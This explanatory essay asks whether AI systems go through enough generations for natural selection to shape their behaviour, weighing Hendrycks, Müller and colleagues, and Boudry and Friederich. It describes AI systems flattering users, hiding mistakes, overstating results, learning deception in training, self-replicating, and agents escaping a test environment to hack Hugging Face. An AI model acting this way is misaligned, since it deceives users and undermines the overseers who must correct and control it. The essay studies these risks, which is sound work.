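# Are there enough AI generations for natural selection to shape how AI systems behave?

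## What a generation is and how selection changes a population

Natural selection makes a trait more common in a population when the individuals that carry it leave more successors than the others do. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain animals and plants, but it does not require genes or bodies. Later writers applied it to ideas, technologies, competing firms and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence. Companies release AI systems, customers keep some and drop others, and developers build new versions from the ones that did well. If systems that flatter their users or gather control for themselves do better, they could become the norm even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that such selection may become a dominant force in AI development.

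Much of the dispute over that argument is about whether competition could change what AI systems are like before people decide what they should be like. Selection works in rounds, and a single round usually changes a population only a little. Selection will have done almost nothing if only a handful of rounds pass before a developer retrains a badly behaved system or a government forbids it, but it may have done a great deal if thousands pass.

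The question concerns dispositions, which are lasting tendencies in how an AI system behaves, such as honesty, flattery or seeking control. A variant is a version that differs from its rivals in something its successors can inherit, so a million identical copies of one chatbot are a single variant. A generation is one round in which variants multiply or disappear at different rates and their successors inherit from them. A company that swaps every copy of its old model for a new one has replaced the whole population, but this counts as a generation only if some versions spread more than their rivals and passed on their traits.

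### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions that remain the usual test of whether selection can operate. The first is variation. Two companies' assistants might differ, for example, in how readily they go along with a user who is wrong. The second is retention, which biologists call heritability, and it requires successors to resemble the versions they come from. A company that trains its next assistant partly on the output of the last one will carry over some of the old assistant's manner. The third is differential fitness, which requires some variants to leave more successors than others. An agreeable assistant would leave more successors than a blunt one if users switched to it and competitors then imitated it.

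These conditions are looser than they may appear. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and accepted cultural transmission. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Selection does not even require organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, copied by an enzyme in a test tube, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. A variant's advantage therefore depends on its environment, and a flattering chatbot that succeeds in the consumer market might do badly as a tool for finding errors in contracts.

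Hendrycks lists several ways retention can happen in AI: customising an earlier agent, imitating its behaviour, or reusing its architecture, data and training environments when building a new one from scratch. He also gives an example of a design passing to a rival company. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

The three conditions for natural selection don't depend on why a variant does well, so they can hold even when people choose which AI systems to copy. Farmers changed cattle by the same arithmetic that changes wild deer. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, researchers at the Hungarian HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research call evolution under human choice the breeder scenario. In their view, human choice does not guarantee that humans get what they want. Farm breeding favoured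 traits that left people in control of the animals, they argue, but breeding AI for ever better test scores may gradually weaken human control. They call the alternative, in which AI systems spread without anyone choosing them, the ecosystem scenario.

### Change through selection and change through transmission

A population can meet the conditions for natural selection and still not change. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2014) gives an example in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but their offspring tend to be a little shorter than they are. Height varies and is imperfectly inherited, and individuals differ in how much they reproduce, yet the average height can stay the same.

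The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, keeps the two influences apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each individual, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the average number. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the change through selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. E(w Δz) is the change through transmission, which is the average difference in the trait between individuals and their own successors, weighted by how many successors each individual leaves.

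Suppose that, of four chatbots, two flatter (z = 1) and two do not (z = 0). One flatterer leaves two successors and the other leaves one, while one non-flatterer leaves one successor and the other leaves none. If every successor behaves like its parent, the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 75%, the covariance is 0.25, and the transmission term is zero. If the developer instead notices the problem and retrains one of the three flattering successors until it stops, the transmission term is −0.25. The two terms then cancel, and the share of flatterers stays at 50% even though customers rewarded flattery just as strongly as in the first case.

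Most of the disagreement about AI evolution is about the sizes of these two terms. People who expect selection to dominate think the covariance will be large and will recur many times, while those who expect designers to dominate think deliberate changes between versions will outweigh it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the equation describes change without assuming what causes it, so settling the disagreement requires observing both terms.

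In organisms the transmission term is often small, because mutations are mostly small and undirected. This may not hold for AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, and a system in this model may have little in common with its parent. Humans decide how much computing power goes to each lineage (a line of successive versions, each built from or modelled on the one before), but the systems determine what the next versions look like. Harris proves that without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise under these rules, and in some cases it falls towards zero. A population can therefore satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still change in ways that selection alone would not produce.

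### How much of the selected difference lasts

Plant and animal breeders use a simpler rule for traits that come in degrees, such as height or yield:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents differ from the average of their generation. The response, R, is how far their offspring differ from that same average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' difference that their offspring keep. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter of an open biology textbook, gives figures from a long-running maize experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the kernels averaged 4.78% oil. The breeders picked 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and those plants' offspring averaged 5.1%. So S was 0.42 percentage points, R was 0.32, and h² was about 0.76. In the terms of the Price equation, selection added 0.42 percentage points and imperfect transmission subtracted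 0.10.

If h² and S stay constant, n generations shift the average by n × h² × S, so ten rounds of selection like the one in 1897 would raise oil content by about 3.2 percentage points. When heritability is close to zero, the average barely changes, however hard the breeder selects (Walsh, 2016).

Hendrycks is right that any resemblance between successive AI systems satisfies the retention condition, but if the resemblance is weak, selection will change the population very slowly. At h² = 0.05, the Illinois breeders would have gained about 0.02 points of oil from the same choice of plants, and would have needed about fifteen generations to match what they actually gained in one. Heritability in AI systems probably varies from trait to trait. A habit could persist for years if it comes from training data that every later version reuses, but could disappear within hours if it comes from a single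 line of instructions.

### Trading advantage against the number of generations

For a trait that a variant either has or lacks, the useful quantity is the odds, meaning the share of the population with the trait divided by the share without it. A variant with 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. Let s be its selective advantage, which is how much faster it multiplies than its rivals in one generation, so that s = 0.1 means 10% faster. Each generation then multiplies the odds by (1 + s). After t generations:

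odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

This is the standard model for organisms that reproduce asexually. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives it by letting two types grow at different constant rates and tracking their proportions. When a variant grows from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of (1 + s), where s is the variant's advantage. That is about 924 generations at a 1% advantage, about 96 at 10%, and about 13 when the favoured variant multiplies twice as fast as its rivals.

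| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Six-month generations | One-month generations | One-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01 | 924 | 462 years | 77 years | 2.5 years |
| s = 0.1 | 96 | 48 years | 8 years | about 3 months |
| s = 1 | 13 | 6.5 years | 13 months | 13 days |

The middle row shows why people who agree on the theory can disagree sharply about AI. With a 10% advantage, a takeover takes 48 years if there is a new generation every six months, which is long enough for several rounds of legislation. It takes about three months if there is a new generation every day.

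A favored variant spreads slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. At s = 0.1, a variant that starts at 1% gains only about a tenth of a percentage point in its first generation. It takes about 25 generations to reach 10%, another 46 to reach 90%, and 25 more to reach 99%. A harmful trait spreading this way would be hard to notice for the first quarter of that time. Because the variant's odds multiply by the same factor each generation, starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only doubles the time to reach 99%, to about 193 generations.

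Real populations sometimes change as quickly as the faster cases in the table. The same chapter describes a macaque infected with an engineered relative of HIV. Researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. A resistance mutation went from undetectable to about 65% of the virus population by week 16, and every virus had it by week 20. The virus goes through roughly one generation a day. If the mutation began as a single copy among an estimated 150,000 viruses when treatment started, the formula gives it an advantage of a little over 50% per generation. The advantage was that large because the drug suppressed nearly all the competing viruses.

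The formula leaves out several things that matter for AI. One is drift, which is change due to luck rather than to the variants' traits. A new variant that exists in only a few places can vanish because one company fails or one customer cancels. Another is that a variant's advantage can change over time. A sales agent that exaggerates might do well while most agents are honest and buyers trust them, then lose that advantage once exaggeration is common and buyers have learned to discount it.

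The formula also assumes exact copying, and correction by developers can change the result substantially. Suppose flattering systems multiply 10% faster than honest ones, but developers find and fix one in ten of the flatterers' successors in every generation. While flatterers are rare, their odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each generation, so they slowly die out. If developers catch only one in twenty, flattery spreads but levels off at about 45% of the population. To eliminate a variant that doubles its odds each generation, developers would have to fix more than half of its successors every time. A modest advantage therefore needs many generations without correction to take over, and modest but regular correction can prevent that.

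Converting generations into calendar time can also mislead. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, points out that a selection coefficient per hour for a bacterium and one per day for a worm are comparable only after each is multiplied by the length of a generation. Likewise, the three-month figure for AI holds only if a variant gains 10% on its rivals every day. If it gains 10% every six months, because that is how often customers reconsider their suppliers, then dividing the six months into daily rounds leaves an advantage of about 0.05% per round, and the takeover still needs 48 years. Hendrycks treats the number of generations, rather than elapsed time, as what matters. That is correct only when shorter generations do not come with proportionally smaller advantages.

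### Spreading a trait and building one

This arithmetic concerns a trait that some members of the population already have. Biologists call such existing differences standing variation, and selection can amplify them immediately. Explaining how a complex trait first arose is a separate problem. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes distribution explanations, which take a set of variants as given and explain how common each one is, from origin explanations, which explain how variants of a certain kind came to exist at all.

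Godfrey-Smith argues that selection helps create new traits as well as sorting existing ones, and he uses the eye as an example. Suppose a genetic background has everything needed for an eye except one last mutation. While that background is rare, the mutation will almost never occur in an individual that carries it. If the background is useful for some other reason, selection makes it common, and the mutation then has many more chances to complete an eye. If the mutation occurs once in a million births, it would take a very long time to appear among ten carriers, but would appear about ten times a generation among ten million. Selection has this effect only if it raises the actual number of carriers and not just their share of the population, and the whole process has to repeat for every step.

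Building a trait that needs many changes is therefore much slower than spreading a single change. If a trait needs ten separate changes, and each must spread through the population at s = 0.1 before the next can start, the process takes roughly 960 generations, or 480 years at six months each, plus the time spent waiting for each change to appear. The stages can overlap in practice, so this figure is rough, but ten sweeps would still take much longer than one.

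The dispositions that worry people about AI fall on both sides of this line. Existing assistants already flatter to different degrees, so selection needs only to favour those that flatter more. A system that seeks control, hides this and keeps the tendency through later retraining would need several abilities that work together. If selection had to assemble that combination from small accidental changes, the longer count would apply, but it may not have to. Godfrey-Smith's argument covers traits that need many changes. When a trait can appear whole in one step against any background, selection doesn't make it more likely to appear and can only spread it. Human engineers and self-designing systems of the kind Harris models can both make large changes in one step. A harmful combination that arose that way, by mistake or as a side effect of something useful, would need 96 generations at a 10%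 advantage to take over, rather than 960.

### Where AI generations might be counted

Lewontin's conditions can hold for genes, cells, organisms and whole populations, and in AI too there are several levels at which they might hold. The smallest candidate for a generation is a single training update. Developers train a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) in a long series of small steps, each of which improves its performance on a batch of examples. Frank shows that this procedure, stochastic gradient descent, has the same mathematical form as natural selection. If each step were a generation, there would be an enormous number of generations. But a population under selection contains many variants at once, some of which multiply faster than others, whereas ordinary training revises a single set of parameters. Frank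 derives gradient descent from selection by shrinking the differences among variants until only one point remains, and the slope of performance at that point then determines the change, as competition among variants did before. Because no rival variants remain, a training update is not a generation on the definition used here.

Frontier models, the most capable general systems at a given time, resemble a biological population more closely. They compete for users, and each new one draws on the data, methods and often the outputs of its predecessors. People also make derivatives by training an existing model further, merging it with another or compressing it. Inheritance is almost literal in these models because a derivative starts with its parent's parameters.

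The agent set-up is the candidate with the shortest generations. An agent is a model given instructions, tools and often a memory so that it can carry out tasks. Its owner can rewrite the instructions in minutes or copy them from someone whose agent does better. The text is copied exactly, but the same instructions can produce different behaviour if the owner switches to another underlying model. Counting every running copy, or instance, would overstate the number of variants, because ten thousand instances of one set-up are still one variant.

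Selection can favour a trait at one of these levels and work against it at another. Lewontin described a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. The mutant particles increase at the expense of the normal ones, but a mould that has only mutant particles dies, so the two pressures limit each other. An AI company could face a similar conflict if agents that overstate their results win most internal contests for work, but customers leave because of the overstatements.

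## The view that AI generations will be fast and plentiful

Hendrycks expects there to be enough AI generations for natural selection to shape AI systems, because each generation could become extremely short. Natural selection often takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a species noticeably because organisms need time to grow up and breed, whereas a program can copy its own code and edit the copy immediately. Hendrycks thinks programs could be modified as fast as the hardware allows, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of AI generations would fit into one human lifetime.

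A million generations over eighty years would mean one about every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds. Hendrycks also writes that an AI could adapt in hours as much as biological evolution might in hundreds of thousands of years. The numbers are at least consistent, since humans go through about 10,000 generations in 250,000 years, and a population with a thousand generations an hour would match that in ten hours.

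These rates come late in a scenario that Hendrycks presents as speculative. Companies begin by handing routine work to AI agents. After the agents go months without needing correction, managers stop checking them, and companies that keep checking lose ground to rivals that don't. Eventually AI systems run the projects that build new AI systems, so the length of a generation no longer depends on how fast people work. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks expects new versions "on a second-by-second basis" once people let AI do nearly everything.

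A thousand edits an hour to a single system count as generations only if rival versions compete between edits. Customers cannot compare two agents in a few seconds, so AI systems or automatic tests would have to choose which versions to keep. The highest estimates of the number of generations therefore assume that people have delegated selection as well as design.

### Inheritance when everything changes quickly

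Hendrycks argues that AI systems can meet Lewontin's retention condition, which requires successors to resemble their predecessors, even if one year's systems look nothing like those of the year before. The condition concerns only neighbouring versions. If each version keeps 99% of the features of the one before it, neighbouring versions are nearly identical, but only half of the original features remain after 69 versions and almost none after a thousand.

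This meets the objection, but speed alone doesn't help a disposition spread. Fast generations favour only traits that are copied reliably and bring a benefit in every generation. If 1% of a disposition's carriers lose it by accident in each generation, it needs an advantage of just over 1% per generation to stay equally common. With a smaller advantage, extra generations make it disappear sooner. At a thousand generations an hour, a disposition with that loss rate and no advantage would lose half its carriers in about four minutes.

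### Why variety speeds adaptation

Hendrycks also argues that a more varied population adapts faster, citing Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself and successors inherit it exactly. The selection term is then the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. If half the variants in a population leave 0.9 successors each and half leave 1.1, the variance is 0.01 and average fitness rises by 1% in a generation. If the two halves leave 0.5 and 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and average fitness rises by 25%.

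The theorem concerns only variance in fitness. Ten thousand agents with different tones and specialities have no such variance if they all spread equally fast. Selection also uses up this variance, because fitter variants crowd out the rest. So the argument depends on a continuing supply of new variants that differ in how well they spread.

Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect a mixed population of AI systems. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI and will adapt general models to their own purposes. Several systems together usually make more accurate decisions than one alone. A mixed population is also less likely to fail all at once, as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease. The demand for specialised systems seems to me the strongest reason, since each buyer has a direct reason to act on it. Resilience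 benefits everyone, so it gives any one company a weaker reason to choose an unusual system, and Hendrycks warns elsewhere in the paper that evolution does not work for the good of the group.

### Web browsers as a precedent

Hendrycks's main example of fast evolution outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple fixed pages. Later ones added video, tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions, and users moved to the browsers that had them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was protected for years because some websites required it and users could not remove it. But it became slow and insecure, more and more sites failed to work in it, and users left. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. All this took a few decades. Hendrycks distinguishes small changes, such as weekly security patches, from the larger ones that appear over years.

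The browser example shows that competition can replace a dominant product and spread the winner's features to its rivals, but it is less useful for counting generations. Thirty years of weekly patches come to about 1,500 versions of a browser, but a patch that goes to every user is not a generation, because no variants compete. The leading browser changed only about three times, from Mosaic to Netscape to Internet Explorer to Chrome. Most of the improvement within each product came from engineers who knew what they were trying to fix, so browsers evolved quickly mainly because each step was large and deliberate.

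### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

A second version of the case centers on large, deliberate steps. It comes from the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative models, agents and robots.

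The paper's breeder scenario, in which people choose which systems to copy, already exists in part. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve a language model's instructions through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning. These searches go through real generations, because variants compete and their successors inherit text or code. But a researcher chose the test used to compare the variants.

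In the ecosystem scenario, nobody decides which traits are selected. Systems that persist, spread, take resources or evade restrictions become more common because they do those things. Müller and colleagues' best evidence for what would follow comes from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no goal. Parasites soon appeared that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Hosts evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded the cooperative forms that arose later. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems.

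Tierra provides good evidence about what would happen in the ecosystem scenario, but little about whether AI will reach it. Its programs could copy themselves from the start, and copying was the only way to succeed, whereas a commercial AI model mostly spreads because somebody pays to run it. According to The Brighter Side of News, the authors consider the move to an ecosystem plausible because anyone can copy and alter open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. They also point to selection happening at several stages that no single developer oversees. One model might therefore be under close human control at one stage and not at another. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

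### How AI could adapt in fewer generations

Hendrycks mostly argues that AI generations will be short. Müller and colleagues add reasons why each generation could achieve more than a biological one. These reasons would matter even if AI generations stayed fairly long.

AI systems can pass on what they learn, because when further training changes a model's parameters, every copy made afterwards has the change. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals evolved this way. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work, but a habit that an AI system picks up in use can become hereditary within a single generation.

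AI systems can also change by design, without waiting for a useful mutation to occur by chance. In The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella compares them with bacteria, which evolve drug resistance quickly because their large numbers and short lives give the right mutation many chances to occur. An AI system could instead create the change it needs. If one random change in a million is useful, a random process needs about a million attempts to find it, while a designer whose ideas work one time in ten needs about ten.

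Finally, separate lineages can exchange finished parts. Bacteria sometimes acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria. Developers can similarly merge two models or add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that alters what a model does. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a further possibility from the paper, in which a language model predicts what function it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code for it. Exchange matters a great deal for traits that require many changes. At a 10% advantage, ten successive changes need 960 generations. If ten lineages develop one change each and trade freely, all ten can spread at the same time, and the total falls towards the 96 generations needed for a single change. This works only if each change is useful without the others.

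In the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" but gives no figure. The three mechanisms make rapid change more likely, but they give weaker support to the claim that selection will decide its direction. The result will tend to follow the aims of whoever chooses which lessons to keep and which parts to combine, whether engineers or AI systems. If AI systems make those choices, selection may or may not have shaped their aims.

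### Timescales and precaution

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes how near the danger is. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In an earlier commentary, he had called the assessment by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstated, and they responded in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. *Reply to Boudry* gives no date or number of generations. They wrote that AI companies disclose too little and that self-reinforcing progress is too hard to predict, so anyone who speculates about timing should do so with "restrained confidence".

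Müller and colleagues base the case for acting now on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. Under that principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further, arguing that because the range of expert opinion on AI includes the possible collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome in that range. This leaves much less room than the Rio wording does to consider what a measure costs and whether it would work. Neither version addresses how many generations AI will go through, so someone could accept the precautionary argument in full and still think that selection will have little effect on AI for decades.

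Müller and colleagues also note that Hendrycks, who comes from AI safety research, shares their intuition. This agreement is some evidence for the view, but they rely on Hendrycks for part of their argument, so the two assessments are not independent.

Their more substantial point is that breeding can go wrong while people are still in charge. Breeders judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, yet a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred disasters. A breeder could keep choosing such a system for its usefulness without seeing the flaw. They add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which makes the problem worse.

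### What the argument assumes

The case for fast and plentiful generations depends on three premises: generations get shorter as AI takes over AI development, variants stay diverse, and human choice weakens. Supporters defend each premise partly with claims about the present, but the claims that would give selection a large role are mostly forecasts.

| Premise | Claimed of the present | Forecast |
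|---|---|---|
| Generations get shorter | Researchers already evolve prompts and small programs by automated search | AI systems modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour |
| Variants stay diverse | Many developers build AI, and users adapt it to their needs | Agents with different goals and limits compete throughout the economy |
| Human choice weakens | Developers understand and direct their systems less fully than they once did | AI systems choose and build their successors, or spread without anyone choosing them |

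Automation shortens only the part of a generation that it automates. Suppose developers take three months to build a new assistant and customers take another three to decide whether it is better than its rivals. If AI cuts the building time to nothing, a generation still takes three months. For a generation to take minutes, the assistant must also be judged in minutes. This is easy when a program can score the result, but hard when success means keeping a client for a year.

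AI systems might also lack the diversity that natural selection requires. Hendrycks considers a future in which one careful laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete. Selection among rival systems would then have little effect, however short the generations were. Hendrycks finds this highly improbable because many useful AI systems already exist and are improving step by step. That is a reasonable basis for expecting several developers, but if they copy one another closely, their systems may still have similar dispositions.

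The evidence that human choice is weakening is mixed. Hendrycks points to a long trend in which programmers first wrote a system's rules, then picked out the features it should attend to, and finally let it learn the features from data. That trend reduced people's control over how a system works inside but did not, by itself, reduce their control over which systems get copied, which the breeder scenario depends on. Müller and colleagues changed their position on that control within a few months. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, they held that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that self-improving systems remained in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. In their July reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and broke into other machines to do so. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution"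 but that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

Hendrycks accepts that the outcome is not fixed. The strength of selection depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how varied they are and how hard their makers compete, and unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could hold it back. In the scenario, generations become very short only after AI systems have taken over AI development with little supervision, so selection across those generations cannot explain how people lose control in the first place. That loss has to begin earlier, while companies and customers still choose among systems and a generation takes weeks or months. At one generation a month, a takeover at a 10% advantage takes eight years. If delegation happens gradually, with each step shortening the next generation a little, the takeover would take less time, but nobody has estimated how much less.

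Müller and colleagues describe how evolution outside training could start from a single system, without the wait. The system might learn to deceive people during training, use that to gain further abilities, and eventually copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. But in this case, training could produce the first dangerous system, and selection would act only once that system had begun to multiply.

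## The view that generations are too few and designers decide

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they don't think it follows that the systems will become selfish or hungry for power. They say that natural selection tends to produce creatures with those traits when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight decides which individuals reproduce. AI companies do decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, and they plan large changes between versions. Boudry has since added that it would take thousands of generations of blind selection to produce a drive to dominate in an AI system, unless someone programmed it in.

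### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions set only a minimum. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith placed populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how Darwinian their evolution is. Its dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how much their success depends on their own traits rather than on accident, and whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness. If most small changes are ruinous, a population cannot improve step by step. Boudry and Friederich give empires as a marginal case, because empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they multiply quickly but have no source of mutations.

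Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to be far from the clear cases of natural selection, partly because developers borrow from one another. Animals inherit from their parents, so the traits in a lineage are passed on together. Suppose one company's assistant wins customers with a better memory and also happens to hide its mistakes. Both traits would become more common if the assistant could spread only by leaving successors, but if rivals copy just the memory feature, the habit of hiding mistakes doesn't spread with it. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix in this way. Their argument applies to harmful traits that spread by accident alongside useful ones, but not to a trait that itself wins customers, because rivals will want to copy it. Bacteria also borrow genes all the time, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve.

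Developers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Aircraft designers learned partly by trial and error, but they also understood some physics and could reject a bad wing without building it. Each such redesign replaces many rounds of selection, and Boudry and Friederich think this would remain true if AI systems became the designers.

Developers can use foresight both when they create variants and when they choose among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because an intelligent selector determines what the process favours even if the variants arise at random. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two definitions of natural selection. AI development satisfies the minimal definition, but so does breeding by humans. The prediction that AI will be selfish is based on what blind selection does in the wild. Hendrycks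 disregards the difference because it matters little in biological theory, but a forecast of which traits will spread depends on who is choosing.

This argument assumes that developers know what they are selecting. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. Training finds internal structures that produce the behaviour developers want, but developers don't know what those structures are. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders didn't know how traits worked either until modern genetics, but still had goals. They also mention that breeding sometimes made crops poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene, as often happened with potatoes. Breeders would discover the poison soon after someone ate the crop, but developers could take much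 longer to discover that a system is dishonest, and might build several successors from it in the meantime.

### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals rather than wild ones. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Many consider house cats only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are fully domesticated. GPT-5 did not arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry says the same of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards evolution without human control, but Boudry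 points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

Domestication can produce very different results, as it did in dogs. Owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and over time many breeds became meek and obedient. This process involved variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. But some owners bred dogs to fight, and an army could likewise breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe.

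Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, challenge the assumption that domestic species are the ones under human control, and find that no proposed definition consistently separates domestic populations from others. Domestication is also not always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can make them less fit for life there, but that some establish themselves anyway. So the analogy describes who controls the copying of AI systems now, but doesn't show that this control will last. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. He expects a long contest with defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than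 a catastrophe.

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the analogy is that farm breeding left people in control, whereas selecting AI for cognitive capacity closes "the very gap that enables human control" (quoted by Boudry). Owners did select dogs for controllability, which partly answers this objection. But no breeder has tried to produce an animal more intelligent than its owner, so domestication offers no precedent for the case that worries Müller and colleagues.

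Boudry cites chess computers as a precedent. Programmers have made them stronger for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster without having become harder to control. This is good evidence that ability can grow without any wish to escape, but weak evidence about general-purpose agents. A chess program deals only with positions on a board and has no information about its operators or means of acting on them, so it could not have become harder to control however well it played.

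In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), offered this as a closer comparison and argued that the agents needed only great skill at pursuing their immediate goal, not malice or consciousness. If that is right, Boudry's claim about drives could be true and still offer little reassurance, because systems can act against people's wishes without a drive to dominate.

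### Many breeders and competitive markets

Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry's PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which is a shorter version of the *Brooms* essay. The essay deals at more length with their objection that nobody is in overall charge of AI breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of an open-weight model spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

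Boudry replies that the many people who select AI systems are like many breeders, which was normal on farms. Thousands of people, deciding separately and often without thinking about the long-term result, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that people's varied tastes make AI less likely to converge on a single type, such as a selfish one, just as dog owners took their breeds in many directions.

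Buyers' preferences cancel out only on traits they disagree about. Suppose half of all buyers prefer cautious agents and half prefer bold ones, and each preference gives the favoured kind a 10% advantage. Across the whole market, neither kind gains. But if all buyers also slightly prefer agents that don't interrupt them to ask permission, both kinds will come to ask less often.

Müller and colleagues also point out that companies may select for docility while later users select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry accepts this but says that the harm would come from human aims, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but the cigarette example also shows that selection by humans can keep producing something harmful for a long time, even when many who choose it would rather stop. Between deliberate breeding and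 natural selection, Darwin placed unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Much of what customers do to AI is probably selection of this kind.

Competition can also favour safety. Boudry and Friederich describe how airlines became much safer while competing for passengers, because customers, regulators and courts punished failure. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than either industry. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. A plane crash is also public, whereas a customer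 may never find out that an agent exaggerated its results. The precedents therefore support their argument best for harms that buyers or regulators can see.

### Why cumulative selection needs faithful copies

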